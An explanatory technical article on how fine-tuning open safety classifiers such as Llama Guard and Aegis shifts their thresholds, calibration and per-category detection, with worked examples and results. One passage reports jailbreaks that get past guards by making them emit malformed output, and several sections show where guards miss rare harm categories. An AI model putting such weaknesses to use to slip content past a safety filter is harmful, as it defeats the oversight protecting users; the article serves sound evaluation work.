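# Fine-tuning open safety classifiers: how their decisions change and whether derived models keep the original's coverage

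## Open safety classifiers and the models derived from them

An open safety classifier, or guard model, is a language model trained specifically to label text entering or leaving an AI system as safe or unsafe. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone can download, run and further train the model. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and later models followed the same approach, including Google's ShieldGemma, the Allen Institute for AI's WildGuard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

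Researchers and companies train these models further when the released version does not suit them. The new model is a derivative of the original, which is its base guard. A derivative starts from everything its base guard had learned, but few studies have checked whether it still detects everything the base guard detected.

### Where a guard sits, and why developers retrain one

An application can run a guard on the user's message, to stop a harmful request before the main model answers, or on the main model's reply before the user sees it. With output filtering, the main model can still answer a harmful request safely, and the guard blocks the reply only if the reply itself is unsafe. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did in some of Meta's internal tests, but it also made the whole system refuse more often.

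A guard classifies content according to a policy (the written rules on what counts as unsafe) and the policy's taxonomy (its list of harm categories). Llama Guard 4 responds to a question about how to make a bomb with "unsafe" and then "S9", Meta's code for indiscriminate weapons. Some guards also have uses other than detecting harm. For example, IBM also offers Granite Guardian for checking whether an answer follows from the documents an application has retrieved, or whether a software agent has invented a function call.

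The moderation services that existed before 2023, such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service, each enforced a fixed policy, and customers could not fine-tune them. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gave both facts as reasons for releasing a guard with open weights. A developer who wants a different policy can try writing it into the guard's prompt. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) gives a ban on all mention of cryptocurrencies as an example of a rule that needs no retraining. According to the same survey, cost, latency and the need for strict adherence to policy led developers to move from general models to ones fine-tuned for moderation.

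Language is another reason to fine-tune a classifier. Meta lists eight supported languages for Llama Guard 3, and Polish is not among them. *Bielik Guard* (2026), which presents a set of Polish classifiers, reports that Llama Guard 3 raises more false alarms on Polish text. In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Guard 3 8B further on Polish data and tested it on 900 Polish items, 50 for each of 14 hazards and 200 safe ones. They scored it by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model flags), averaged over the classes. F1 on the safe-or-unsafe decision improved most with the largest training mix, rising from 0.840 to 0.938. That mix improved F1 on naming the right category least, from 0.459 to 0.485, while a much smaller mix raised it to 0.575. The annotators worked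 by correcting labels that a Llama Guard model had predicted, which may have slightly raised the baseline's scores.

Specialist domains raise a similar problem, because a guard trained on everyday conversation may miss harm phrased in technical jargon. Kwak, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, collected 58,928 labelled prompts from specialist sectors and trained a guard on part of them. The guard beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. However, the specialist test set came from the same collection as the training data, which favours their model.

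### How Meta built the first Llama Guard

Inan and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of three sizes of Meta's general language model, mainly because a small model is cheap to run. They took the opening human messages from Anthropic's public dataset on harmlessness and used an internal Llama model to write responses, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's in-house red team, staff who probe models for harmful behaviour, then labelled every prompt and every response separately. The researchers randomly split the resulting 13,997 prompt–response pairs 3:1 between training and evaluation.

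The first Llama Guard's taxonomy had six harm categories, and the 6,769 unsafe prompts were spread very unevenly across them. Criminal Planning had 3,915, Violence & Hate 1,750, Regulated or Controlled Substances 566, Sexual Content 283, Guns & Illegal Weapons 166, and Suicide & Self-Harm 89. A 3:1 split leaves roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training and 22 for testing. That test set provides little evidence of the model's ability in that category, and testing whether a derived model has kept the ability would need more prompts than Meta used.

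Training ran for 500 steps, about one epoch (one pass through the data), on one machine with eight GPUs. All the fine-tuning data was in English.

Each training example is a prompt with four parts, followed by the correct output. Inan and colleagues illustrate the format with a conversation about a tiger.

| Part | Contents | In the tiger example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An instruction to check either the user's messages or the agent's | Check the agent's messages |
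| Policy | Numbered categories, each with a description of what is and is not allowed | Violence and Hate is O1, Sexual Content O2, Criminal Planning O3, and so on |
| Conversation | The text to classify | A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo |
| Output format | First line "safe" or "unsafe"; if unsafe, a second line listing the violated categories | "unsafe", then "O3" |

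When the task line is changed to ask about the user's question, the correct output is "safe", because asking how to buy a tiger breaks none of the rules. Meta's model can work as two different classifiers, depending on how that line is worded. The words "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at one step, so the probability of the first token can be used as a score. The researchers also varied the list of categories between training examples so that the verdict would depend on the list in the prompt.

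### Three terms for the training

In instruction-tuning, each training example is an instruction followed by the answer the developer wants. The model learns to predict the next token, as in ordinary language-model training. If *x* is the whole guard prompt and *y* the correct verdict, training lowers −Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎), which makes the correct verdict more probable given the prompt. The language model itself acts as the classifier, with no separate classification layer, and training shifts its probability towards one of two words. Llama 2 7B without this training produced only malformed output when Inan and colleagues asked it for verdicts. The term "instruction-tuning" does not specify how many of the model's weights are updated.

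Full fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. In *ThinkGuard*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained every parameter of Llama Guard 3 8B for four epochs, at an initial learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the rate used for the first Llama Guard. The data came from BeaverTails, a public set of human-labelled prompts and responses, and a larger model supplied a written explanation for each label. The loss adds a term for the correct label to a term for the explanation. Neither term measures agreement with Llama Guard 3's earlier verdicts, so an old ability survives this training only if the new examples exercise it or happen not to disturb it.

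LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix *W* and trains a small correction beside it:

*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

For a matrix with *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The rank *r* is small, and α scales the correction. When *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and the rank is 8, *W* holds about 16.8 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 65,536. NVIDIA chose rank 8 and α = 32 for *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025), and applied the correction to only two kinds of matrix in the model's attention layers. IBM publishes LoRA adapters that adapt Granite Guardian to narrower tasks. Detaching the adapter restores the base guard exactly, but while it is attached, the correction acts on every input, including those from harm categories that the new data didn't cover.

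### Derivatives, siblings and successors

Whether a guard model retains an earlier model's coverage depends on where its weights came from before the last round of training, which product names don't reliably show.

In *AEGIS*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024) made NVIDIA's first Aegis guards by fine-tuning Llama Guard with LoRA at rank 16, for three epochs on 11,000 samples. They replaced Meta's six categories with their own broader taxonomy, which included the label "Needs Caution" for ambiguous cases. They trained the Defensive version to treat those cases as unsafe and the Permissive version to treat them as safe, so comparing the two tests how one labelling choice changes a guard's verdicts.

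Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, trained the second Aegis guard from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general chat model, instead of from Llama Guard, so it has none of Llama Guard's training. *AEGIS2.0* describes the new guard and Llama Guard 3 as sharing a starting model. This is slightly imprecise, because Meta's model card for *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the version before chat training. Neither guard was trained from the other. NVIDIA's 2025 guard also started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, although its prompt repeats much of Llama Guard's wording.

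Llama Guard 3 and 4 are successors to the first Llama Guard. For version 3, Meta moved to a newer general model, reused the English data from the first version, and added data for other languages and for tool use, under a taxonomy of 14 categories. The smaller *Llama-Guard-3-1B* started from the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B and has 13 categories. For Llama Guard 4, Meta took Llama 4 Scout, a model whose layers each contain one shared block and sixteen specialised ones, deleted the specialised blocks, and trained the rest on data from two Llama Guard 3 models plus new material. Meta reused data between versions but not weights, so if Llama Guard 4 misses something that Llama Guard 3 caught, the miss is not a case of forgetting during fine-tuning.

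IBM Research fine-tuned *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B* (2024) from a general model, Granite 3.0 8B Instruct. *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* is a derivative of Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, although it is numbered like the next release in the series. IBM made it by removing about 30% of the 3.1 model's parameters and retraining the rest on the same data.

A model trained on a guard's verdicts or categories, but not from its weights, is also not a derivative. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) trains much smaller classifiers on Llama Guard 3's outputs, without using its weights. Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained Llama Guard 3 itself, which makes that model a derivative, but the Polish guard they released is not one, because they built it by training HerBERT, a Polish text model, on Llama Guard's categories.

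Other derivatives are available in public repositories but have little documentation. According to its model card, *laaj_9k_3epochs* is a LoRA adapter trained on Llama Guard 3 8B. The card's section on intended uses and limitations contains only the placeholder "More information needed".

The table sets out the lineages, with the parents of three more guards from the list of baselines in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026).

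| Guard | Starting weights | Relation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Llama 2 7B | First of its line | Inan and colleagues |
| Aegis Defensive and Permissive | Llama Guard | Derivatives (LoRA) | Ghosh and colleagues (2024) |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | Successor to Llama Guard | Meta |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Llama 3.2 1B, pretrained | Successor to Llama Guard | Meta |
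| Aegis 2.0 guard | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Sibling of Llama Guard 3 8B | Ghosh and colleagues (2025) |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Sibling of the Aegis 2.0 guard | NVIDIA |
| ThinkGuard | Llama Guard 3 8B | Derivative (full fine-tuning) | Wen and colleagues |
| Polish-trained Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 3 8B | Derivative | Krasnodębska and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Llama 4 Scout, cut down | Successor to Llama Guard 3 | NVIDIA |
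| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | Granite 3.0 8B Instruct | First of its line | IBM Research |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | Derivative (cut down and retrained) | IBM |
| ShieldGemma | Gemma 2 | No guard among its parents | *GuardReasoner-Omni* |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No guard among its parents | *GuardReasoner-Omni* |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Qwen3, instruction-tuned | No guard among its parents | *GuardReasoner-Omni* |

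Changes much milder than retraining can also shift a guard's results. Meta distributes a version of Llama Guard 3 8B with its weights rounded to eight bits, which involves no new examples. On responses in languages other than English, the rounded version's recall was 0.785, against 0.805 for the original. A gap that small could be noise, and Meta rightly calls the two comparable. Further training is a bigger change. ThinkGuard, which was trained on BeaverTails, had an F1 of 82.3 on that dataset against Llama Guard 3's 64.5, but 75.4 against 77.2 on OpenAI's moderation dataset.

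Qwen3Guard classifies text as safe, controversial or unsafe. In *guard-lora-t1c-mlp*, Jha trained a LoRA adapter on the feed-forward layers of the 0.6-billion-parameter version and describes the result as "a guard adapter that lost an output class". The base model's weights stayed frozen, which suggests that a derivative can lose some of the original's behaviour even when it keeps all of its weights.

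## The decision boundary: scores, thresholds and ranking

A guard model reaches its verdict by choosing between two words. After processing the guard prompt, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more probable as the next one. The verdict depends on the gap between two logits at the first output position:

*d* = *z*(unsafe) − *z*(safe)

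Ignoring all other tokens and rescaling the two remaining probabilities to add up to 1 gives the guard's score, its probability for "unsafe":

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Guards that answer "yes" or "no" work the same way. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) computed this score for nine guards on 12 datasets.

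The guard flags an input when the score reaches a threshold *t*, or equivalently when *d* ≥ ln(*t*/(1 − *t*)). Taking the more probable of the two words amounts to a threshold of 0.5, where the cut-off for *d* is 0. A threshold of 0.9 raises the cut-off to about 2.2, so the guard flags fewer inputs.

### How training changes verdicts

The model's last layer computes each word's logit as the dot product of a vector that represents the input and a vector of weights for that word. If training adds the same vector to the representation of every input, every gap changes by the same amount *b*. This uniform shift keeps the inputs in the same order and affects verdicts in the same way as lowering the cut-off by *b*. Real training never shifts every gap by exactly the same amount, but it can come close.

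Training can also re-rank inputs by raising the gap for some kinds of text and lowering it for others. For example, training on new examples of financial fraud might raise the scores of fraud prompts while the scores of self-harm prompts fall.

A guard can also lose its output format and stop answering with either word. The formula for *p* still returns a number, because it uses only the two words' logits, even if both words have become very improbable. Anyone testing a derivative should therefore also check the two words' total probability. When Llama 2 produced malformed output in Meta's tests, Inan and colleagues set its ranking score to zero. Alam and Talukder (2026) report in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* that all of Granite Guardian's outputs became ambiguous after fine-tuning on harmless data.

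The invented example below compares a uniform shift with a re-ranking. Each cell gives the gap *d*, followed by the verdict at a cut-off of 0.

| Input | Correct label | Base guard | After a shift of +1.5 | After re-ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | Safe | −4.0, pass | −2.5, pass | −4.0, pass |
| How to kill a Python process | Safe | −1.0, pass | 0.5, flag | −1.0, pass |
| Finding a stranger's home address | Unsafe | −0.5, pass | 1.0, flag | 1.0, flag |
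| Hiding self-harm from a doctor | Unsafe | 0.5, flag | 2.0, flag | −2.0, pass |
| Building a pipe bomb | Unsafe | 3.0, flag | 4.5, flag | 3.0, flag |

The shift causes two decision flips, inputs on which the derivative and the base guard disagree. Both go from pass to flag. A positive uniform shift cannot flip a decision from flag to pass, because it raises every gap. Re-ranking also causes two flips here, but in opposite directions. The guard now catches the address request and misses the self-harm request. It still catches two of the three harmful requests and raises no false alarms, so a report of only recall and the false-alarm rate would show no change.

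F1 depends on the verdicts at one threshold. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall as the threshold is lowered past each input's score, so it depends only on the order of the scores. In the example, the shift raises F1 from 0.80 to 0.86 and leaves AUPRC at a perfect 1.00, while re-ranking leaves F1 at 0.80 and lowers AUPRC to 0.92.

A change in F1 with a stable AUPRC suggests that the threshold moved, but doesn't prove it, because the ranking can also change without affecting AUPRC. Changes in ranking can offset each other, and swapping two inputs with the same correct label doesn't affect AUPRC. AUPRC also depends on the test set's mix of labels. A random ranking scores about 0.13 on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts of which 13% are toxic, and about 0.31 on OpenAI's moderation set, so AUPRC results from different datasets are not comparable.

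### How the share of unsafe examples shifts the score

One cause of a near-uniform shift is the proportion of training examples with an "unsafe" label. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, use Bayes' rule to split a guard's verdict into the evidence in the text and the prior share of each label. Taking logarithms gives the gap for an input *x*, where π is the share of unsafe examples:

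*d* = ln[P(*x* | unsafe) / P(*x* | safe)] + ln[π / (1 − π)]

If two training sets differ only in their shares of unsafe examples, π₀ and π₁, the evidence term is the same for both and cancels out:

Δ*d* = ln[π₁ / (1 − π₁)] − ln[π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

Raising the share of unsafe examples from 50% to 65% adds 0.62 to every gap, and raising it to 80% adds 1.39. An input that scored 0.40 under the balanced data would score 0.55 at 65% and 0.73 at 80%, so either change would move it from safe to unsafe at a threshold of 0.5. Llama Guard's own data was nearly balanced, with 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,228 safe ones, so its prior term is only −0.07.

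The formula assumes that both sets contain the same kinds of unsafe examples and the same kinds of safe ones. It also assumes that the loss weights all examples equally and that training runs long enough for the scores to match the true proportions. A derivative trained briefly at a low learning rate may shift by only part of the predicted amount. If a developer adds unsafe examples from a single new category, the evidence term changes too, and the shift will not be uniform.

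### Two labellings of the same data: Aegis

Ghosh and colleagues trained both Aegis guards from Llama Guard on the same examples. They counted the ambiguous "Needs Caution" items as unsafe for the Defensive guard and as safe for the Permissive one. They then tested both guards and the original Llama Guard on two outside datasets and a held-out part of NVIDIA's own data.

| Guard | OpenAI moderation set, AUPRC / F1 | ToxicChat, AUPRC / F1 | Aegis test set, AUPRC / F1 |
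|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (base) | 0.845 / 0.76 | 0.664 / 0.58 | 0.930 / 0.62 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.844 / 0.68 | 0.699 / 0.64 | 0.941 / 0.85 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.847 / 0.77 | 0.703 / 0.68 | 0.941 / 0.76 |

On OpenAI's set, the three AUPRC values are within 0.003 of each other, while F1 ranges from 0.68 to 0.77. On Aegis's own test, the two derivatives have the same AUPRC to three decimal places, but their F1 scores differ by 0.09. Training changed where the cut-off fell much more than it changed how well the guards ranked these inputs overall.

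The base guard's error rates explain why the same change helped on some datasets and hurt on another. Liu and colleagues report that, at its default threshold, Llama Guard missed 53.0% of toxic prompts in ToxicChat and wrongly flagged only 1.4% of non-toxic prompts. On the prompt-only part of the Aegis test, it missed 39.9% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 3.2% of safe ones. A guard with so many misses and so few false alarms gains from flagging more. On OpenAI's set, where safe items outnumber unsafe ones by more than two to one, it already flagged 8.4% of safe items. Flagging more of them would lower precision quickly, which fits the Defensive guard's drop in F1.

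The comparison with the base model is seriously confounded because both the weights and the prompt changed. Ghosh and colleagues ran Llama Guard with Meta's six-category policy and both derivatives with NVIDIA's longer one. Meta's policy has no category for profanity, harassment or personal information, which make up over a fifth of the unsafe annotations in NVIDIA's full dataset. Llama Guard could follow its instructions perfectly and still pass many items that NVIDIA's annotators labelled unsafe. Some of the rise in F1 from 0.62 to 0.85 probably comes from giving the derivatives the rules the annotators used.

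Llama Guard's AUPRC on ToxicChat varies with the test conditions. Inan and colleagues measured 0.626 with ToxicChat's definitions in the prompt, while Ghosh and colleagues got 0.664 from the same weights with Meta's default policy. This 0.038 difference is about as large as the derivatives' apparent gains of 0.035 and 0.039, so those gains are weak evidence that training improved the ranking. A cleaner experiment would run all three guards under both policies and publish the score for each input.

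On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 clearly dangerous prompts, the base model caught 87, the Permissive guard 98 and the Defensive guard 100. The base model missed up to a quarter of the prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The gains are real at the default threshold, but the set has no safe prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would also score 100. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the guards are better at detecting dangerous prompts or just have a lower cut-off.

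Ghosh and colleagues also tested 30 jailbreak prompts from Tree of Attacks with Pruning, an automated attack method. They counted an attack as successful if the guard's output contained neither "unsafe" nor the name of a harm category. The success rate was 66.67% against the base model and 33.33% against a LoRA-trained version. Many of the successful attacks made the guard repeat a token, write nonsense or output nothing, so part of the improvement may be that the LoRA-trained version keeps to the output format more often.

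### Measuring the shift on a blank prompt

Liu and colleagues measured the guards' scores on inputs with almost no content. When the prompt was a single space, Llama Guard gave "safe" a probability of 75.5%, the Permissive guard 53.1% and the Defensive guard 29.4%. The corresponding gaps are −1.13, −0.12 and 0.88, so training raised the gap by 1.0 in the Permissive guard and 2.0 in the Defensive guard.

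The label-balance formula predicts a smaller difference between the two derivatives than the measured 1.0. The Aegis test set has 639 unsafe, 412 safe and 148 ambiguous items. If the training data had a similar mix, 65.6% of it was unsafe for the Defensive guard and 53.3% for the Permissive guard, so the formula predicts a difference of 0.52. The formula assumes that each class contains the same kinds of text in both runs, but NVIDIA moved the ambiguous texts from one class to the other. A blank prompt is very ambiguous, so an unusually large shift on it makes sense.

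The shifts are smaller when the whole prompt is the word "unsafe". The Defensive guard's gap is 0.75 above the base guard's, and the Permissive guard's is 0.12 above. Training evidently didn't add a constant to every gap. But a change that raises low gaps more than high ones can still keep all inputs in order, and a different threshold would then undo its effect on verdicts. Two artificial prompts are too few to establish that pattern, and the guards' policies probably differed in this test as well.

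### Calibration of guard models

A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Among all verdicts that it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort *N* verdicts into bins *B*ₘ by confidence and average the difference between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

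ECE = Σₘ (|*B*ₘ| / *N*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

If a guard reports 95% confidence throughout and is right 75% of the time, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 20%. Liu and colleagues found errors of about that size in most guards. Over seven sets of prompts, the average ECE was 28.5% for Llama Guard, 22.7% for Aegis Defensive, 22.0% for Aegis Permissive and 14.4% for WildGuard, the lowest of the six guards tested on prompts. Most guards were overconfident. On one large test set, most of Llama Guard's scores were above 90% confidence. The Aegis guards' scores were less extreme.

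The averages don't show the large changes in both directions on individual datasets. The Defensive guard's ECE was 16.4% on Aegis prompts, against 29.6% for the base guard, but 30.2% on OpenAI's set, against 9.0% for the base. A developer who relied on the base guard's scores on OpenAI's set, for example to send every input between 0.4 and 0.6 to a human reviewer, couldn't keep the same range for the derivative.

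Temperature scaling and contextual calibration are two common ways to correct scores without retraining. Temperature scaling divides every gap by a constant *T*, chosen on labelled examples. When *T* is above 1, scores move towards 0.5, but each gap keeps its sign and the order stays the same, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 and AUPRC don't change. Contextual calibration divides the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" by those the guard gives a blank input, then rescales them. This shifts every gap by the same amount, because it subtracts the blank input's gap from each one.

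Contextual calibration therefore gives a check on Aegis. Both derivatives used NVIDIA's policy, so comparing them with each other avoids the confound in the comparison with the base. Before correction, the ECE of the two guards differed by as much as 14.5 points. That difference was on OpenAI's set, where the Defensive guard was at 30.2% and the Permissive guard at 15.7%. Subtracting the Defensive guard's blank-prompt gap lowered its ECE on that set to 15.6%, and brought it to within 2.3 points of the uncorrected Permissive guard's on all 11 datasets in Liu and colleagues' main comparison of correction methods. Guards with equal ECE can still disagree on individual inputs, but such close agreement on so many datasets is the best published evidence that the treatment of "Needs Caution" mostly shifted the scores.

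The correction based on a blank input does not improve calibration for every guard model. On OpenAI's dataset, it raised WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 33.8% to 58.7%.

Later studies confirm that a model can do well on one of ranking, calibration and verdicts but poorly on another. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guards, including an Aegis model, with six general language models on balanced sets of about 200 items each. Where the guards' training data did not overlap with the test, their expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.13, against 0.205 for the general models. All four guards raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Good calibration does not guarantee good detection. Among the five general models that Hu ranked, the one with the lowest ECE missed 54% of harmful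 content.

Lek and colleagues report AUPRC and F1 for 12 existing guards, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. On ToxicChat, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard ranked prompts best, with an AUPRC of 0.905, but its F1 was only 0.690. NVIDIA's NemoGuard had a lower AUPRC (0.820) but a higher F1 (0.768). A developer choosing by F1 would pick NemoGuard, although Qwen3Guard might well do better with a different threshold.

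### When a new threshold repairs a derivative

Resetting the threshold works if the derivative has kept the base guard's ranking of inputs. In the five-input example, raising the threshold from 0 to 1.5 after the shift restores all the original verdicts. A threshold of 0.75 is better still, because it flags the three unsafe inputs and passes the two safe ones. After re-ranking, no threshold separates the unsafe inputs from the safe ones, because any threshold low enough to flag the self-harm request, at −2.0, also flags the question about Python, at −1.0.

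A developer can find out which case applies by running both guards on the same inputs with the same policy and recording the gaps. The developer then sets the derivative's cut-off so that it wrongly flags the same share of safe inputs as the base guard, and counts decision flips on a separate set. If few flips remain, the earlier ones came mainly from a shift. If many remain, in both directions, the derivative has re-ranked the inputs. Matching the false-positive rates requires plenty of safe examples. With 1,000 of them, a rate of 2% is based on about 20 errors, and its margin of error is roughly 0.9 percentage points either way.

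Lek and colleagues' results suggest that changing the threshold would help some guards more than others. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of chatbot responses, the smallest ShieldGemma had an AUPRC of 0.909 but an F1 of only 0.262. It ranked most unsafe responses above most safe ones but scored too few of the unsafe ones above 0.5, so a lower threshold should help greatly. Llama Guard 4's AUPRC on ToxicChat was only 0.560. A new threshold could trade some misses for false alarms, but it couldn't make the guard classify ToxicChat well.

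The right threshold also depends on where the guard will run. Hu weighs errors by the share of harmful content π and by λ, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

If a guard's scores are calibrated to its traffic, flagging every input that scores at least 1/(1 + λ) minimizes this cost. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.09. Temperature scaling matters at this threshold because it can move inputs across any cut-off other than 0.5. However, as Lek and colleagues point out, developers often don't know what share of their traffic is unsafe, and a threshold tuned on a balanced benchmark may be wrong for a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

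Users of a derived model can't move its threshold if the service returns only the verdict and not the probabilities behind it. If the model no longer answers with "safe" or "unsafe", the developer has to restore that format before adjusting the threshold, and the gap between the two logits may by then carry little information.

A single threshold also can't correct score shifts that differ between harm categories, and overall AUPRC may not show them. In NVIDIA's full dataset, 190 of the roughly 12,600 unsafe annotations (1.5%) are for suicide and self-harm. On a test set with that mix, a derived model could rank every self-harm item below all the safe ones and lose only about 0.01 of AUPRC, which is about as much as both Aegis guards gained on NVIDIA's own test.

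## Coverage of a harm category, and how to measure its loss

Saying that a guard "covers" self-harm can mean that its policy lists self-harm, that its training data include examples of it, or that the guard flags it in tests. A guard can meet any one of these conditions without the others, and only detection protects users. Coverage is therefore best defined as recall on a category at a stated false-positive rate (the share of safe items the guard wrongly flags). Retention is how much of the base guard's coverage a derivative keeps.

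Adding a category to a policy takes one line of text, but training a classifier to detect it takes examples, which are scarce for some categories. Inan and colleagues wrote that they did not claim perfect coverage of their own policy. Besides the 89 self-harm prompts, their data had only 166 weapons prompts. About 124 of these were used for training, and they had to cover guns, explosives, biological agents and chemical weapons. Ghosh and colleagues list 66 annotations for sexual content involving minors in a dataset of about 26,500 items. They trained the Aegis guards on 11,000 samples, which would include about 27 examples of this category if it was equally rare there.

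The number of training examples in a category is a poor guide to how well a classifier detects it. On Meta's own test, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.842 on self-harm prompts but only 0.692 on sexual content, which had three times as many training examples. Its base model, Llama 2, had probably learned a lot about suicide from ordinary text, so a few dozen examples may have been enough to link the subject to the word "unsafe". The self-harm score is rough because it comes from about 22 prompts.

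### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose a company that makes war games removes violence from its policy and trains a derivative to allow it. The derivative passes violent prompts, as it should, and its recall on violence drops to zero. To find out whether it can still detect violence, a tester has to put that category back into the policy in the classifier's prompt. If recall recovers, the derivative kept the ability. If it doesn't, anyone who later builds on the derivative has lost that category. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar idea to test image guards. One of its scores measures whether a guard judges the same image correctly under two policies that require opposite verdicts.

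If a derivative merges two of its base guard's categories, recall on the merged category can stay level while recall on one of the original two falls. Llama Guard, for example, treats violence and hate as one category, while Aegis separates them. The tester should keep the original label on each test item and calculate recall for each original category, whatever category code the derivative outputs.

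A guard can also flag a harmful item under the wrong category. The Polish-trained Llama Guard 3, for example, was much better at telling safe from unsafe text than at identifying the right category. If the application blocks everything the guard flags, the wrong category makes no difference. But if it sends self-harm messages to a crisis line and blocks other flagged messages, someone whose self-harm message is miscategorized may get a refusal instead of help. Detecting harm and identifying its category therefore need separate recall figures.

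Finally, recall can rise just because a derivative flags more inputs overall. The base guard might have reached the same recall with a lower threshold, which is why the definition of coverage includes a false-positive rate.

### Scoring one category at a time

Inan and colleagues describe two ways to score a single category. In one-versus-all scoring, the guard's prompt lists only that category, and every item outside it counts as a negative, including items that are harmful in other ways. In one-versus-benign scoring, the tester leaves out the other harmful items, so the only negatives are safe ones.

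The choice between one-versus-all and one-versus-benign scoring can change a guard's measured precision a lot. Suppose a test has 100 self-harm prompts, 900 prompts with other harms and 1,000 safe prompts. A guard flags 90 of the self-harm prompts, 180 of the other harmful ones and 20 of the safe ones. Its recall on self-harm is 90% under both methods. Its precision is 31% (90 of 290 flags) in one-versus-all scoring, which counts flags on other harms as false positives, and 82% (90 of 110) in one-versus-benign scoring, which leaves those prompts out.

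One-versus-benign scoring can be too generous, as Inan and colleagues acknowledge, because it leaves out items from other harm categories, which are the hardest negatives. For example, a threat against someone else is easier to confuse with self-harm than a recipe is. Inan and colleagues used this method for the commercial services they compared with Llama Guard, and the stricter one-versus-all method for Llama Guard itself. But one-versus-all scoring also penalizes a guard that recognizes harm well but ignores the list of categories in its prompt. To test for retention, it makes more sense to measure recall on the category's own items and false positives on safe items, and to report confusion between categories separately.

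AUPRC is as hard to compare between categories as between datasets. In one-versus-all scoring on Meta's data, a random ranking would score about 0.28 for criminal planning and 0.006 for self-harm, so Llama Guard's respective scores of 0.927 and 0.842 have very different baselines.

### Testing a guard against someone else's policy

OpenAI's moderation service had an AUPRC of 0.035 on weapons prompts in Meta's test, where a random ranking would score about 0.02. The service had no weapons category, so the result shows a mismatch between OpenAI's and Meta's policies and is little evidence of how well the service detects the harms it was designed for.

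Matching categories by name only partly solves the problem. Some categories have no counterpart (Google's Perspective API has none for self-harm), and others overlap. Llama Guard does not distinguish between hate, hate that calls for violence, and violence, which are separate categories in OpenAI's dataset. When Inan and colleagues scored it on each of OpenAI's categories, they counted a correct "unsafe" verdict under the wrong category as an error. Even policies with identical category names can differ on which content is acceptable.

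A common workaround is to reduce every label to safe or unsafe, as *UniGuard* (2026) does for guards whose labels differ from its own. This makes F1 scores comparable across guards but removes the information about individual categories. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) instead varies the policy, training image guards on one of five policies and testing them on the others. It notes that developers usually train and test a guard under a single policy.

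The same problem arises when a tester compares a derivative trained with a new policy to its base guard. As with Aegis, the fairest solution is to run both guards under both policies. The base guard's results under the old policy are the reference. The derivative's results under the old policy show what it retained, and its results under the new policy show what its users get. Running the base guard under the new policy shows how much of any improvement comes from the prompt alone.

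### How an average can hide a loss

Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe prompts, 900 from common categories and 100 from a rare one.

| Prompts | Number | Caught by base guard | Caught by derivative | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common categories | 900 | 720 | 810 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Rare category | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 840 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

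Overall recall rises by four points, even though the derived model now misses 70 of the 100 rare prompts. Giving each category equal weight helps only if there are few categories. With 14 categories, if recall falls by 0.50 in one and rises by 0.10 in each of the others, the equally weighted average still rises by almost 0.06. Reporting results separately for each category keeps the average from hiding such a loss. *Poly-Guard* (2025) similarly reports separate scores for eight domains.

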